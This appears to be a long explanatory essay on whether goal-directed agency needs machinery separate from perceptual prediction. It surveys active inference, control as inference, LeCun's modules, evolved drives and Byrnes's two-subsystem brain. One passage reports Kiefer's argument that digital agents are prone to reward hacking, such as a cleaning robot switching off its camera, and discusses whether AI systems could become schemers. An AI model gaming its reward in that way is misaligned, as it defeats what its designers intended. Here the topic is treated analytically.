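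Van de Cruys and colleagues deny that beliefs and desires are essentially different. They describe direction of fit as a negotiation that depends on how confident the brain is that it can make a prediction come true. A child who thinks of herself as a maths whiz has something like a goal, which may drive her to study. If she keeps failing, she may revise it, as she would a belief. They also argue that ordinary talk of desires is circular, as when we say that people give to charity because they want to be charitable, whereas their theory offers a way people could learn goals. That complaint is fair against lazy explanations, but the child could equally have had both a belief about her ability and a wish to be good at maths, and after failing she might give up the belief and keep the wish.

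*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) makes a similar objection, that a single state can't represent both that my hand is at my side and that I would like it to be holding a mug. To cause a movement, the prediction "my hand is on the mug" has to outweigh the evidence of where the hand is, and giving more weight to one means giving less to the other. In the temperature example with vp = 0.01, the expectation has 99% of the weight and the reading has 1%, so when the body is at 35 degrees, the estimate is 36.98. Active inference therefore requires the brain to turn down its perception of a movement until the movement is complete. Yet people reaching for something can watch their hand and correct its course if it gets knocked aside. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same difficulty for speech. Klein reports a blunter version from Wolfgang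 Schwartz, that we would have to act by hallucinating that we had already succeeded.

Swapping the variances in the temperature formula suggests an answer to the objection. If the sensors are precise (vs = 0.01) and the expectation is looser (vp = 1), the best belief is 35.02, which is nearly correct, and F is still 1.98, which only warming can remove. The body then registers that it is cold and still has an error to act on. This works because the formula separates the belief m, which follows the evidence, from the expectation p, which does not. If the brain revised p as it revises ordinary expectations, p would drift towards 35, the error would shrink, and the body would stay cold. So the theory can meet the objection by keeping a separate target that does not change with experience, which is very like a dial.

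Yon and colleagues also point to addiction. People can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. A defender of the theory could describe this as two predictions, "I will take it" and "I won't enjoy it", so the case does not refute the theory outright. But it suggests that the two predictions rely on different mechanisms, which is most of what the engineer argues.

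Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that Friston's followers have in practice already separated wanting from believing. They distinguish two theories that share a name. In the older one, an agent acts because it holds optimistic predictions that it resists revising, such as the confident prediction of 37. The newer one, which dates from 2015 and uses expected free energy, represents the agent's knowledge and preferences in separate tables of numbers. Table A contains the observations to expect in each situation, B contains how situations change under each plan, and C contains the preferred outcomes.

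Suppose C favours seeing red, and the agent explores a world where everything is blue. The agent updates A until it expects blue everywhere, but C still favours red. The agent now believes one thing and wants another, as Hume's followers say agents do. Friston and his colleagues call the contents of C prior beliefs, but as Junker and colleagues point out, "belief" in this mathematics means only a probability distribution. Whether such a distribution works as a belief or a desire depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

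### Learning what to want

A theory that has only predictions must also explain how desires change. Junker and colleagues report Klein's argument about someone who learns that the tap water is contaminated. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" can drive action only if it withstands contrary evidence. Otherwise, someone who went thirsty for a long time without drinking would stop expecting to drink. Yet the person must drop the prediction as soon as they hear about the contamination. Building this exception into the prediction would mean adding others for salt water, stolen water and every other case. If desires are separate from predictions, the person can just stop wanting tap water and leave their other beliefs as they were.

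In 2021, a group led by Noor Sajid tried using only one kind of learning. Their simulated agents learned the contents of C as they learned everything else, from how often things happened, so an agent came to prefer whatever outcomes it met often. Where obstacles were more common than the goal, the agents learned to prefer the obstacles and sought them out. Junker and colleagues compare this to a diner who orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and decides that it must be his favourite. Real diners can dislike a dish after one bite. The simulation is important to this debate because it shows what happens when predictive learning is an agent's only source of values.

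When such agents learn something useful, it is often because someone chose good behaviour for them to learn to predict. In a 2009 simulation by Friston and his colleagues, the researchers first showed the agent the correct sequence of movements without letting it intervene. When they then let it act, it made its observations match what it had learned to expect. AlphaGo's first stage of training similarly used prediction to reproduce expert moves.

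*Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) defends the theory by arguing that certain predictions, called "first priors", take priority over the rest and motivate us. This describes a need such as warmth reasonably well. The engineer would ask what gives those predictions their priority. If the answer is a special innate mechanism, the two sides differ mainly in what they call that mechanism.

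### Reward rewritten as the probability of success

Engineers have also merged choosing with inferring, but they start with reward and turn it into a probability. Sergey Levine set out this method, called control as inference, in a 2018 tutorial. Engineers using it suppose that the agent has already succeeded and work out what it probably did, rather than looking for the action that will bring the most reward.

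To do this, the engineer adds to the agent's model a variable that is 1 if a step went as well as it should, and defines its probability by the reward:

p(success | state, action) = eʳ

The logarithm of the probability of success is then the reward. Rewards have to be zero or less so that no probability exceeds 1, but an engineer can usually arrange that by subtracting a constant. Suppose one action brings a reward of −1 and another −3, and the agent is equally likely to take either before considering success. Their probabilities of success are 0.37 and 0.05. Given that the agent succeeded, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it took the better action at 88%, and the agent then chooses that action 88% of the time. This turns reinforcement learning into the kind of problem perception solves, working back from a result to its likely cause.

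The method needs a safeguard to keep what the agent wants from distorting what it believes, which bears on whether wanting and believing can be one process. Suppose a safe option always brings −1, while a gamble brings 0 half the time and −10 the other half. The gamble is much worse on average, at −5, but its overall probability of success is about 0.5, compared with 0.37 for the safe option. An agent that assumes it has succeeded and infers its action from that would choose the gamble 58% of the time, because it would also be assuming good luck. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) describe the usual solution, which is to stop the assumption of success from altering the agent's beliefs about how the world responds to its actions. The agent then compares average rewards and picks the gamble less than 2% of the time.

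Millidge and colleagues compare control as inference with active inference and find that they differ mainly in where they put value. Control as inference leaves the agent's model of the world accurate and attaches success to it as an extra variable. Active inference instead biases the model itself, so that the agent predicts that it will get what it prefers. As a result, active inference agents seek out information, while the standard form of control as inference explores only at random. Both methods still need something to bias inference towards good outcomes. Millidge and colleagues write that inferring the state of the world and one's own actions from a model with no values in it "will not by itself lead to adaptive behaviour".

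So describing wanting as predicting does not remove the separate source of value. In control as inference, the source is easy to find because the reward, r, appears in the formula. If we swap the rewards of the two actions in the first example, the agent's preference reverses, although its beliefs about the world stay the same. In active inference, the source is in the prior, where it is easier to miss. A recent engineering paper, *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), says that active inference needs no explicit reward function. But its model has one distribution that links observations to states of the world and a separate one over preferred future observations, which the paper describes as encoding goals and which someone still has to specify.

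The theory is also hard to test on behaviour, because a theorist who can explain an animal's choices in one vocabulary can often restate the explanation in the other. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives a formulation equivalent to active inference from optimal control theory, which engineers use to find the actions that minimise a cost function. Yon and colleagues note that any plausible biological system, even a birch tree, behaves as though it has a predictive model of its surroundings, and this doesn't show whether the tree has separate parts for perceiving and wanting. Finding out whether a brain does requires looking inside it for a target that stays fixed while beliefs change.

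One recent proposal doesn't need the optimistic prior. In *A Foundational Theory for Decentralized Sensory Learning*, Mårtensson, Enander and colleagues (2025) suggest that every sensory signal in a cell or a brain represents a problem, and that learning consists of reducing these signals. Reducing sensory activity would then be the only reward a brain needs. An animal couldn't achieve this just by sitting in the dark, because hunger is also a signal and grows stronger the longer the animal goes without food. As evidence that the principle is very old, they cite an experiment in which an amoeba short of nutrients learned to cross a barrier of unpleasant chemical to reach food, and crossed it faster the next time.

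The theory is a series of conjectures, mostly by employees of the company IntuiCell, and the amoeba's behaviour also fits several other accounts of learning. The theory, too, relies on a source of value that is not learned. On this theory, an animal cares about low blood sugar because evolution gave it a sensor that fires when blood sugar is low. If the sensor fired when blood sugar was high instead, the animal would learn to starve under the same rule.

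## The case for a separate architecture: what an agent has that a perceiver lacks

The blood-sugar sensor is the sort of part that Alexander's engineer thinks a perceiver lacks. But the engineer in the 2016 post never specified the "novel architecture" that agency needs, and later writers have proposed different answers. Some list abilities that perceiving systems don't have, some design an agent with a module for each job, and some argue that only a living body can want anything.

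Those who argue for a separate architecture can all point to something that an image recogniser or a text predictor lacks, but a system may lack an ability only because no one has trained it to have it. To show that agency needs a new architecture, someone would have to give an ordinary network a suitable training signal, a memory and a body, and find that it still couldn't pursue goals.

### Abilities that a predictor may lack

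In her essay *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* (2023), the writer Sarah Constantin doubted that language models, or the other main lines of AI research, would provide adequate world models, causal inference, or goals that survive a change of ontology (the set of concepts a system uses to represent the world). She took the danger of an AI with real agency seriously but didn't expect anyone to build one soon. A post introducing her essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, says she expected it to take more than ten years (*[Link] Sarah Constantin*).

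An agent needs a world model to keep track of the things its goals involve. Someone who wants to get a cat out of a tree needs to keep track of the cat, the tree and the ladder in the garage, even when they are out of sight. A system that had learned only which words tend to follow which might write a fluent paragraph about the rescue without being able to tell whether the ladder would reach. This requirement is the easiest to reconcile with the biologist's view, since a system can learn about cats and ladders by predicting, just as it can about tigers. One reader on the forum doubted that inspecting a network's weights could reveal whether it had a world model or only word associations. If so, neither Constantin nor her critics could use the weights to show whether a world model was there.

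Causal inference is the ability to work out what an action would change. "Agency requires reasoning about the consequences of one's actions," Constantin wrote, and good prediction doesn't guarantee that kind of reasoning. Suppose a barometer's needle is low on two days in ten. Storms follow 80% of low readings and 10% of high ones, so there are storms on 24% of days. After a high reading, a predictor would correctly give a storm a 10% chance. An agent that wanted dry weather and knew only these correlations might hold the needle up every day, but storms would still come on 24% of days because the needle doesn't cause them.

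Forum readers disagreed about how special this ability is. One doubted that people have it innately, because the difference between correlation and causation is so hard to explain to someone who doesn't know it. Another replied that people are very good at it in everyday life, and that no one who feels the wind and sees the trees swaying thinks the trees are causing the wind. The first reader had been thinking of cases where one event follows another, such as a baseball player who once wore odd socks, played better and kept wearing them. Another reader made the more useful suggestion that AI systems could learn about causes by playing video games, where they can easily try things out. If that works, the predictor lacks experience of acting, which engineers can provide by changing its training.

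It is harder to see how training alone would keep a goal intact when the system's concepts change. In the 1780s many chemists thought heat was a fluid. Their successors learned that it is the motion of particles, but they still wanted warm houses. An engineer might give a robot the goal "keep variable 7 high" because variable 7 in its perceptual network tracks the temperature of the room. If retraining moves temperature to variable 12 and leaves variable 7 tracking the brightness of the curtains, the robot will open the curtains instead of heating the room.

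Constantin's example was a chess program, which generally can't play from a board format it wasn't trained on. One reader answered that it's easy to connect a vision network to a chess network and have the pair play from pictures. Another pointed out that this takes two networks and connecting code, which people have to supply. The first reader also noted that translation systems can translate between two languages without having seen direct translations between them. This is better evidence that one learned representation can serve several formats. Still, a system could recognise the same thing in two formats but have a goal that refers to it in only one. Of Constantin's three requirements, this one comes closest to requiring a new part, which would keep the goal tied to the same outcome while the representation changes.

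Readers also argued about whether predictors might already be capable of agency without showing it. One reader argued that an AI need not start with a goal, because it will act like an agent when a prompt requires it. Another objected that this assumes the AI is capable of agency, and that an AI without that capability will just do badly on the prompt. The first replied that ChatGPT already behaved a little like an agent when asked to make a plan. Experience since 2023 supports the first reader, as agents built on language models now complete software tasks that take skilled people hours. These agents may not have all three of Constantin's abilities in full, but a long task does require some grasp of what one's actions will change.

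### What happened to machine vision

An engineer might read Constantin's list and decide to build each ability separately, then join them. *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, an essay in The Transmitter for neuroscience readers, warns against this by comparing agency with vision.

In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the mammalian visual cortex processes images in stages. Cells they called "simple" respond to edges at particular angles, and "complex" cells combine information over a wider area. Computer scientists took this as a plan for building a machine that could see. They worked separately on detecting edges, inferring shape from shading and estimating motion, and intended to combine the pieces later. For decades the resulting programs were brittle, failing when the lighting changed or when one object partly hid another.

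The writer expects the same of agency. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the behaviour that a mouse makes look simple when it raids a pantry day after day. We can't expect robust pursuit of goals to emerge just from combining modules for perception, planning and action. The hardest part may be understanding how competing objectives work together, such as the mouse's need to eat, avoid the cat and get back to its young.

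The history of machine vision is a good reason to be wary of modules, but it is poor support for a separate architecture. The field improved sharply after 2012, when researchers trained large neural networks on over a million labelled photographs and let them learn their own edge detectors. This general learning method, given plenty of data, outperformed hand-built modules. If agency follows the same course, engineers will train one large network to act, which is closer to the biologist's prediction.

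The history doesn't entirely favour the biologist, though. The networks that succeeded in 2012 were convolutional, which means they apply the same small detector at every position in the picture. Researchers chose that wiring, and it helped a lot. The networks also learned from labels, which an animal lacks, and the essay's point about competing objectives suggests that a good training signal for agency would be much harder to find.

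The Transmitter essay's evidence from AI is weaker than its historical evidence. The writer observed that people could not yet trust an agent based on a language model to navigate the US National Institutes of Health website and submit a grant proposal. The observation applied to the products of the time, and such a failure could come from poor training as easily as from a missing part of the architecture.

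### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun did much to develop convolutional networks and had seen learned systems beat hand-built ones, but he still proposed an agent made of modules. His position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), set out an architecture for agents that would learn world models and act from "intrinsic motivation". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists six modules, all differentiable. This means an algorithm can calculate how a small change in a module's input would affect its output, and use the result to adjust the modules that supplied the input. The modules can therefore learn together, which partly answers the objection from the history of vision.

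Suppose the agent is a cleaning robot whose battery is down to 15%. The perception module estimates the state of the world, including the battery, the dirty carpet and the charger in the next room. The actor proposes sequences of actions, such as finishing the carpet or going to charge, and the world model predicts the states each would produce. The cost module turns the predicted states into a single number, called energy, which course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) describe as the agent's level of discomfort. The actor looks for the sequence with the lowest energy.

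The cost has two sources, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost is built in, and learning can't change it. A VentureBeat article on the proposal gives hunger, thirst, pain and fear as the equivalents in people and animals. The critic is trained to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. Suppose that over the next minute, finishing the carpet has an intrinsic cost of 1 for the robot, and going to charge has a cost of 3 because it leaves dirt behind. If the robot counted only that minute, it would keep cleaning. But the critic has learned that a flat battery leads to high costs later, so it adds 20 to the first plan and 2 to the second. The totals are 21 and 5, so the robot goes to charge. The critic does the same job as V in the reward prediction error formula, but estimates future costs instead of future rewards.

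The short-term memory records states and their costs so that the critic can learn from them. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task, for example by setting perception to look for doorways instead of dirt.

This design supports the engineer's case less than the diagram suggests. All six modules can be neural networks that learn by the same method, although the wiring is specialised and one source of the training signal, the intrinsic cost, is fixed. Most of the learning would also be prediction. In slides for an April colloquium, LeCun (2022) wrote that predicting hidden parts of its input gives a system millions of bits per sample, while labels supplied by people give it 10 to 10,000 and reward gives it a few bits for some samples. So the biologist could accept nearly all of the agent and ask only where the intrinsic cost came from. LeCun (2023) later presented the same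 modules as "Objective-Driven AI", a name that emphasises the part the biologist has most trouble explaining.

The boundaries between the modules may also blur in practice. A configurator has to learn how to adjust the world model, the cost and the actor, which seems to require training them together at least part of the time. As the modules adapt to one another, they become harder to replace individually and less like separate parts.

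Engineers had built some of these parts before LeCun proposed them. AlphaGo's policy network was an actor, and a second network, which estimated who would win, was a critic. The two networks were very similar in structure, so a critic doesn't seem to need a new kind of network. The scorer that applied the rules of Go was the intrinsic cost.

Since 2022 the most direct progress has been on perception and the world model. In 2025 a team at Meta that included LeCun released V-JEPA 2, a system that learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting missing parts. The team then used about 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version that predicts the results of an arm's movements. Robot arms controlled by this version could pick up objects and put them down in laboratories that were new to the system. The system tried out sequences of movements in its model and chose the one whose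 predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal, which a person had to supply. The robot had no equivalent of hunger and no critic or configurator, so the experiment did not test whether the complete design would work.

No one has shown that an agent needs LeCun's complete design, either. The leading agents of 2026 are mostly language models that developers have trained further and connected to tools, and they have no separate module for intrinsic cost. LeCun could reply that they would be better agents with one. He may be right, but that claim is weaker than saying that a perceiver can't become an agent without such a module.

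### A drive too simple to think

Language-model agents rely on some of the "normal programming" that Alexander's engineer expected. Developers run the model inside a harness, a program that sets the objective, provides tools, checks the work and decides when to retry or stop. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes replacing part of the harness with an adaptive drive inside the agent. A language model, the "ego", would work out how to do things, and a simpler "id" would influence whether the agent continued, stopped or changed what it was doing. The paper uses Freud's terms only as labels for these two jobs.

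The idea is plausible because a system can be intelligent without being an agent, or be an agent with almost no intelligence. An essay on the website The Deep Dish gives a pocket calculator as an example of the first, since it solves hard problems but does nothing until someone uses it, and an amoeba as an example of the second. Shkolnikov similarly starts from a bacterium, which has no nervous system but moves towards nutrients by changing how often it turns.

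The experiment tested whether useful control could arise in something too simple to reason. A simulated body moved around a dish containing food. In the main tests, its controller was a formula with only 20 adjustable numbers that turned sensor readings into forces. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down twenty times more slowly near food. When a controller expired, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen survivor replaced it in the same body. Controllers that kept the body near food therefore lasted longer and left more copies, although none received a reward or information about how much time it had left. Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages in each condition and repeated each condition three times.

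In the first simulated world, a built-in guidance signal already pushed the body roughly towards the food. Selection favoured controllers that added a constant backward push, which slowed the body so much that its heading froze and it settled just inside the feeding zone. A constant push that used no sensors worked equally well, so the controllers hadn't learned to steer. A hand-built controller that steered by its sensors performed better.

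Shkolnikov then made the guidance signal out of date, so the trick no longer worked well. The controllers came to use a sensor that gave the direction of the food. In the three runs, they kept the body near food 68%, 74% and 86% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the starting population, 40.5% for the best constant push and 67.4% for the hand-built controller.

The last test swapped left and right in the food sensor. Populations that could no longer mutate steered away from the food and spent less than 1% of their time near it. In populations that continued to mutate, the controllers' response to the sensor reversed, and all three runs recovered to above 40.5%. When the food was moved to a different source instead, the mutating populations reached 80%, 54% and 72%, compared with 43%, 17% and 20% for those that could no longer mutate.

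This is a small working example of what Constantin asked for. The meaning of a signal changed, but the system kept seeking the same outcome because the clock depended on the food itself, not on the sensor's reading. The robot with the goal "keep variable 7 high" had no such link to the room's temperature.

But someone had to connect the clock to the food. If the clock had run more slowly away from food, controllers that avoided food would have spread. Shkolnikov accepts that persistence acts as a measure of fitness for the population, and claims only that no individual controller received an objective. The source of value still exists, one level up, as it does with the rewards that Singh, Lewis and Barto searched for. The controllers also had a built-in guidance signal, so they didn't find their direction entirely by themselves.

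It's also doubtful that the controller is a drive. It turns readings into movements, which makes it a policy, and it never has to choose between two pursuits, which is what the id is supposed to help with. A single controller can't adapt either. Adaptation happens when one controller replaces another, which is why Shkolnikov attributes agency to the population and the body together.

Shkolnikov acknowledges that the study did not connect a drive to a language model or test whether a drive could carry over from one task to the next, and that the results do not show that the method would work with a larger controller or a different body. Three runs are also too few to compare ways of adapting. In one comparison, with fixed-size mutations, the three runs ended at 44%, 53% and 5%.

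So the experiment supports the claim that goal-directed behaviour doesn't require intelligence. The engineer's argument depends on a different claim, that an intelligent network can't acquire a drive through further training and must have one attached. The experiment didn't include an intelligent network, so it can't test that claim.

### Bodies that have to keep themselves going

A real bacterium also makes its own parts. Its membrane holds in the chemicals that build the membrane, and if this process stops, the bacterium dies. Jaeger (2023), of the University of Vienna, considers this a fundamental difference between organisms and algorithms. Living systems can set their own goals because they make themselves, whereas an algorithm's target function comes from outside.

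This explains well where the reward r comes from. Food is good for the bacterium because it keeps the bacterium going, and no programmer had to decide that. The explanation is incomplete, since some animals, like the salmon, pursue goals that shorten their lives. Evolution shaped those goals, and it is as external to the salmon as a programmer would be.

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio turned a similar idea into an engineering proposal in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Homeostasis keeps internal conditions, such as temperature, within a range the body can survive. They suggested building robots from soft, vulnerable materials with sensors throughout, so that a robot could detect threats to its own condition and act to stay within its safe range. They thought such a machine might acquire a source of motivation and something like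 feelings. But an ordinary neural network could control this robot if it received signals from the body and learned from them. The proposal calls for a new body and a new training signal, and the biologist could accept both.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that this isn't enough if the controller is a digital computer. He separates an AI that behaves as though it shared our values from one that "values anything at all", and he thinks the second kind needs different hardware. On his view, knowledge has few physical requirements, because any lasting trace can store information for a system that can decode it. Desire, however, has to start action from within, and in living things it draws on the random activity of their matter, which their structure channels without suppressing.

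A digital computer's circuits suppress small fluctuations as noise, so that every transistor reads as either 0 or 1. Kiefer compares this to a sign made of flaming letters, where the message depends only on the shape of the letters and any other bright material would work as well as fire. He argues that in a brain, fluctuations in the neurons are part of the beliefs and desires themselves. He calls for "mortal computation", in which the software can't outlive the hardware or move to another machine.

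Some of Kiefer's claims are about behaviour, and evidence could count against them. He expects digital agents to be prone to reward hacking, that is, scoring well in ways the designer didn't intend. A cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess might switch off its camera. People do something similar when they take addictive drugs, but they sometimes have reasons to stop, while an agent that only maximises reward would have none. He also argues that a digital agent has no motive to rewrite its most basic controls, because it could judge the change only by the cost function it already has. People, by contrast, deliberately change their habits and can even weaken innate fears. Partly for these reasons, he doubts that digital systems will become successful schemers.

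The argument about reward hacking applies best to an agent that calculates its reward and tries to raise it. AlphaGo's policy network had no reward to tamper with after training. The argument about rewriting controls is also less decisive than it seems, because a program can include rules for changing its own targets. It can't change its most basic rules, but people can't change the chemistry of their neurons by deciding to, either. Kiefer would answer that variation at that level affects what a person wants. A program that used random numbers to revise its targets would have something similar, at least in its behaviour.

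Kiefer's account of genuine caring is much harder to test. He mentions a colleague's suggestion that taking random numbers from hardware instead of software would be a first step towards the right kind of computation, although in living things the connection to hardware runs through the whole system. If one robot used random numbers from a good algorithm and an otherwise identical robot used noise from a circuit, an observer couldn't tell them apart by watching them, even if the second were a little closer to caring about anything.

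A machine can also pursue an objective stubbornly without caring about it. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the website of the AI risk book If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It kept pursuing a win, but no one supposes it had a passion for chess. An engineer who only wants to know what would make a perceiver pursue goals can therefore set aside most of the argument from living systems. That argument is still relevant to whether the goals would matter to the machine. Kiefer thinks this question is important because, if AI systems that valued nothing replaced people, even those who would welcome more advanced successors to humanity would have to consider that a disaster.

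## The intermediate view: a shared learning system with a separate source of values

The part the engineer wants to add might be quite small. Steven Byrnes thinks most of the brain is a general learner, as the biologist expects, and that a much smaller set of innate circuits supplies its rewards and drives. He explains this division in *Two subsystems*, a post in his series on the safety of brain-like AI, last revised in January 2026.

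### A large learner and a small teacher

Byrnes's learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia. He says it "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless to the animal early in life (they may only make it twitch) but become useful as experience adjusts its connections. Genes still specify its general wiring and learning rules. Similarly, engineers choose an artificial network's layers and learning rule before training, but its weights start out random.

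The steering subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits are mostly innate. Byrnes compares them to what programmers call business logic, code that meets one specific requirement, such as a line in tax software that attaches a certain form if the customer lives in California. A brain needs similar rules. Vomiting requires it to contract certain muscles and release certain hormones. When an animal is short of food, it should feel hungry, its cortex should start getting rewards for finding food, and its growth and fertility should decrease. These rules are close to the ordinary programming that Alexander's engineer expected, although they are implemented in neurons.

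Some of these rules work without the learning system. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark blob overhead, often a bird of prey, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. A mouse that had to learn to flee by trial and error might be killed before it learned.

Other rules train the learner. According to Byrnes, the cortex of a squirrel and that of a person run similar learning algorithms but learn different things mainly because they get different rewards. In his deliberately simplified example, the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

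Both subsystems perceive, so the division between them isn't a division between perception and motivation. The visual cortex belongs to the learning subsystem, while the superior colliculus gives the steering subsystem its own, cruder vision. Taste and smell signals also go to both. The neuroscientist David Linden has used this duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design, but Byrnes says he would deliberately build it into an AI. The visual cortex may well learn to detect expanding dark blobs, but genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will do so, so they can't connect those neurons to the circuit that triggers running. They can connect an innate detector to it. The learning subsystem is also needed, because no innate detector could have evolved for the smell of one particular tree.

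### How a thought gets a score

Crude detectors can reward an animal for sugar on its tongue, but it is harder to see how they could make a person walk to the kitchen because there is cake in the fridge. The thought of the cake is a pattern of activity in the cortex, and the steering subsystem has no concept of cakes or fridges.

Byrnes's solution is a set of perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. He places most of them in and around the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia. Each one learns to predict a single steering signal, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or crying, from activity in the cortex.

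For example, suppose the predictor for sweet taste has one input that is active when the child thinks of cake and another that is active when the child thinks of the kitchen. Both connections start at 0. When the child eats cake in the kitchen, the prediction is 0 but the taste signal is 1. If each active connection changes by 0.4 of the error, both rise to 0.4. The next time, the child is in the kitchen without cake, so the prediction is 0.4 but the taste signal is 0, and the kitchen connection falls to 0.24. If the two experiences keep alternating, the cake connection approaches 1 and the kitchen connection approaches 0. The predictor has then learned to respond to the child's concept of cake, wherever that concept formed, without genes specifying its location.

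The whole system then works as a loop:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as going to the kitchen to eat cake.
2. The predictors score it. They might give a high score for a sweet taste and a low one for goosebumps, and one of them estimates the thought's valence, or how good it is overall.
3. The steering subsystem combines the scores with its own information about pain, hunger and so on, then accepts the estimate of valence or overrides it.
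4. If the verdict is good, the thought persists and can control the muscles. If it is bad, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.
5. The steering signals that follow correct the predictors, and the verdict trains the cortex to come up with better thoughts.

This resembles the critic and intrinsic cost in LeCun's design, but a critic that outputs only one number can't indicate what kind of good or bad thing is coming. Byrnes's predictors signal to the steering subsystem that the thought involves something sweet, salty, or likely to lead to crying.

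### What each side gets

On the intermediate view, the biologist is right about nearly all of the brain. The same broad kind of learning machinery is used for perception, planning and estimating future value, and a goal such as getting out of debt depends on concepts found only in this learning system. Byrnes also weakens the objection that the basal ganglia are far older than the neocortex. He points out that the earliest vertebrates already had a pallium, the tissue that in our lineage became the neocortex, the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. A simple learning system may therefore be as old as the machinery that selects actions. The telencephalon, the division of the brain that mostly overlaps with the learning system's cortex and striatum, takes up 22% of a frog's brain, 45% of a crocodile's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a person's. Byrnes takes this as a sign that flexible intelligence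 needs a very large learning system.

The intermediate view agrees with the engineer that the reward r has a separate source. That source is a collection of specific circuits, which enlarging or slightly altering the cortex would not produce. In Byrnes's account, the hypothalamus, Alexander's own example of a motivational structure, is one of the parts of the brain least like the cortex.

Byrnes suspects that a brain needs some innate drives even to become intelligent. Curiosity is the obvious candidate, but it has no direction on its own, so a learner with only curiosity might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Newborns seem to have brainstem mechanisms that draw their attention to faces and speech. Byrnes thinks an adult mind could probably do without innate curiosity, since it will have learned that finding things out helps it get what it wants.

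Byrnes thinks of the two subsystems as gears in one machine. In his view, a learned cause such as freedom can motivate someone only if innate drives are behind it. He therefore rejects the idea that reason sits in the cortex and appetite below it, so that a hunger striker's wish for freedom comes from the cortex and the wish to eat from the brainstem.

He also distinguishes his account from the triune brain, an old theory in which evolution added an emotional layer and then a reasoning layer on top of a lizard's brain. He admits the two look alike, but says the theory is wrong about the history, because vertebrates had both a learner and something to steer it from the start.

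### Where evolution did its detailed work

In his Asterisk essay "The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience", Adam Marblestone argues that if the learner is general, most of what evolution designed for each species should be in the signals that train it. His 2016 paper with Wayne and Kording had proposed that different areas of cortex have different cost functions. He divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and thinks that engineers have largely mastered the first two but barely explored the third. The title is a response to the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that simple general methods with enough computing power outperform methods full of hand-made detail.

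Survival would not work as a reward for an individual animal, because an animal that died could not learn from its failure. Marblestone argues that evolution instead built many intermediate rewards. Food and warmth feel good immediately, and so do play and exploration, which teach skills the animal will need later. The thirst penalty that helped Singh, Lewis and Barto's simulated agents was an intermediate reward signal of this kind.

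Laughter illustrates how such a signal could spread to new things. In Byrnes's theory, innate circuits make a baby laugh when it detects mild danger but is basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A predictor learns which situations set the circuits off, and over the years these come to include awkward silences and jokes. Researchers have found circuits of this kind in tickled rats, but the extension to jokes is still conjecture.

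Birdsong is a better-documented case of reward that depends on learning. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond when a note is closer to or further from the memory. The same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. No innate detector could contain the older bird's particular song, so the reward must depend on something the young bird has learned. Marblestone suggests that the bird first builds a predictor-like evaluator of how well its notes match the memory and then uses it to train its singing. This fits the findings, but it is his interpretation of them in light of Byrnes's theory.

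Marblestone is defending a view he has held for years, and he says the theory is far from validated in its details. He thinks testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects. It is also hard to tell whether training signals are the main thing AI lacks, as he claims, because some of the brain's advantage may come from a better learning rule or from a body that lets it try things out from birth.

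### The rats that changed their minds about salt

Rats usually avoid very salty food, but a rat whose body is short of sodium will seek it out. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge used this to test whether an animal whose needs change has to relearn the value of a cue.

The researchers showed rats a lever and then squirted an intensely salty solution into their mouths. The rats soon learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that caused a sodium deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. When the lever next appeared, the rats went to it at once and nibbled it. No salt came with the lever this time, so the rats had no chance to discover that salt now tasted good.

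A learner that stored a single value for the lever would not behave like this. If that value is −5, the deficiency doesn't change it, so the rat should still retreat. Each time the lever then appears without salt, the learner corrects part of its error. If it corrects half, the value rises to −2.5, then −1.25, and so on towards zero, but never becomes positive.

Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks with Motivation*, describe a simple alternative based on earlier work by Berridge and Jay Schulkin:

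felt reward = m × r

Here r is the amount of the thing on offer, and m is how much the animal currently needs it. With r = 5 for the salty solution, a rat with plenty of sodium has m = −1 and a felt reward of −5. When the rat is short of sodium, m becomes +1 and the felt reward is +5. If the rat has learned that the lever means salt, and works out the value only when it has to choose, the value changes sign as soon as m does, without any change to the connections in the brain.

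An animal has many needs, so the full model represents them as a vector, with one number each for thirst, appetite and so on. The network receives this vector and the animal's position in the world as inputs, and estimates the total future reward for each action.

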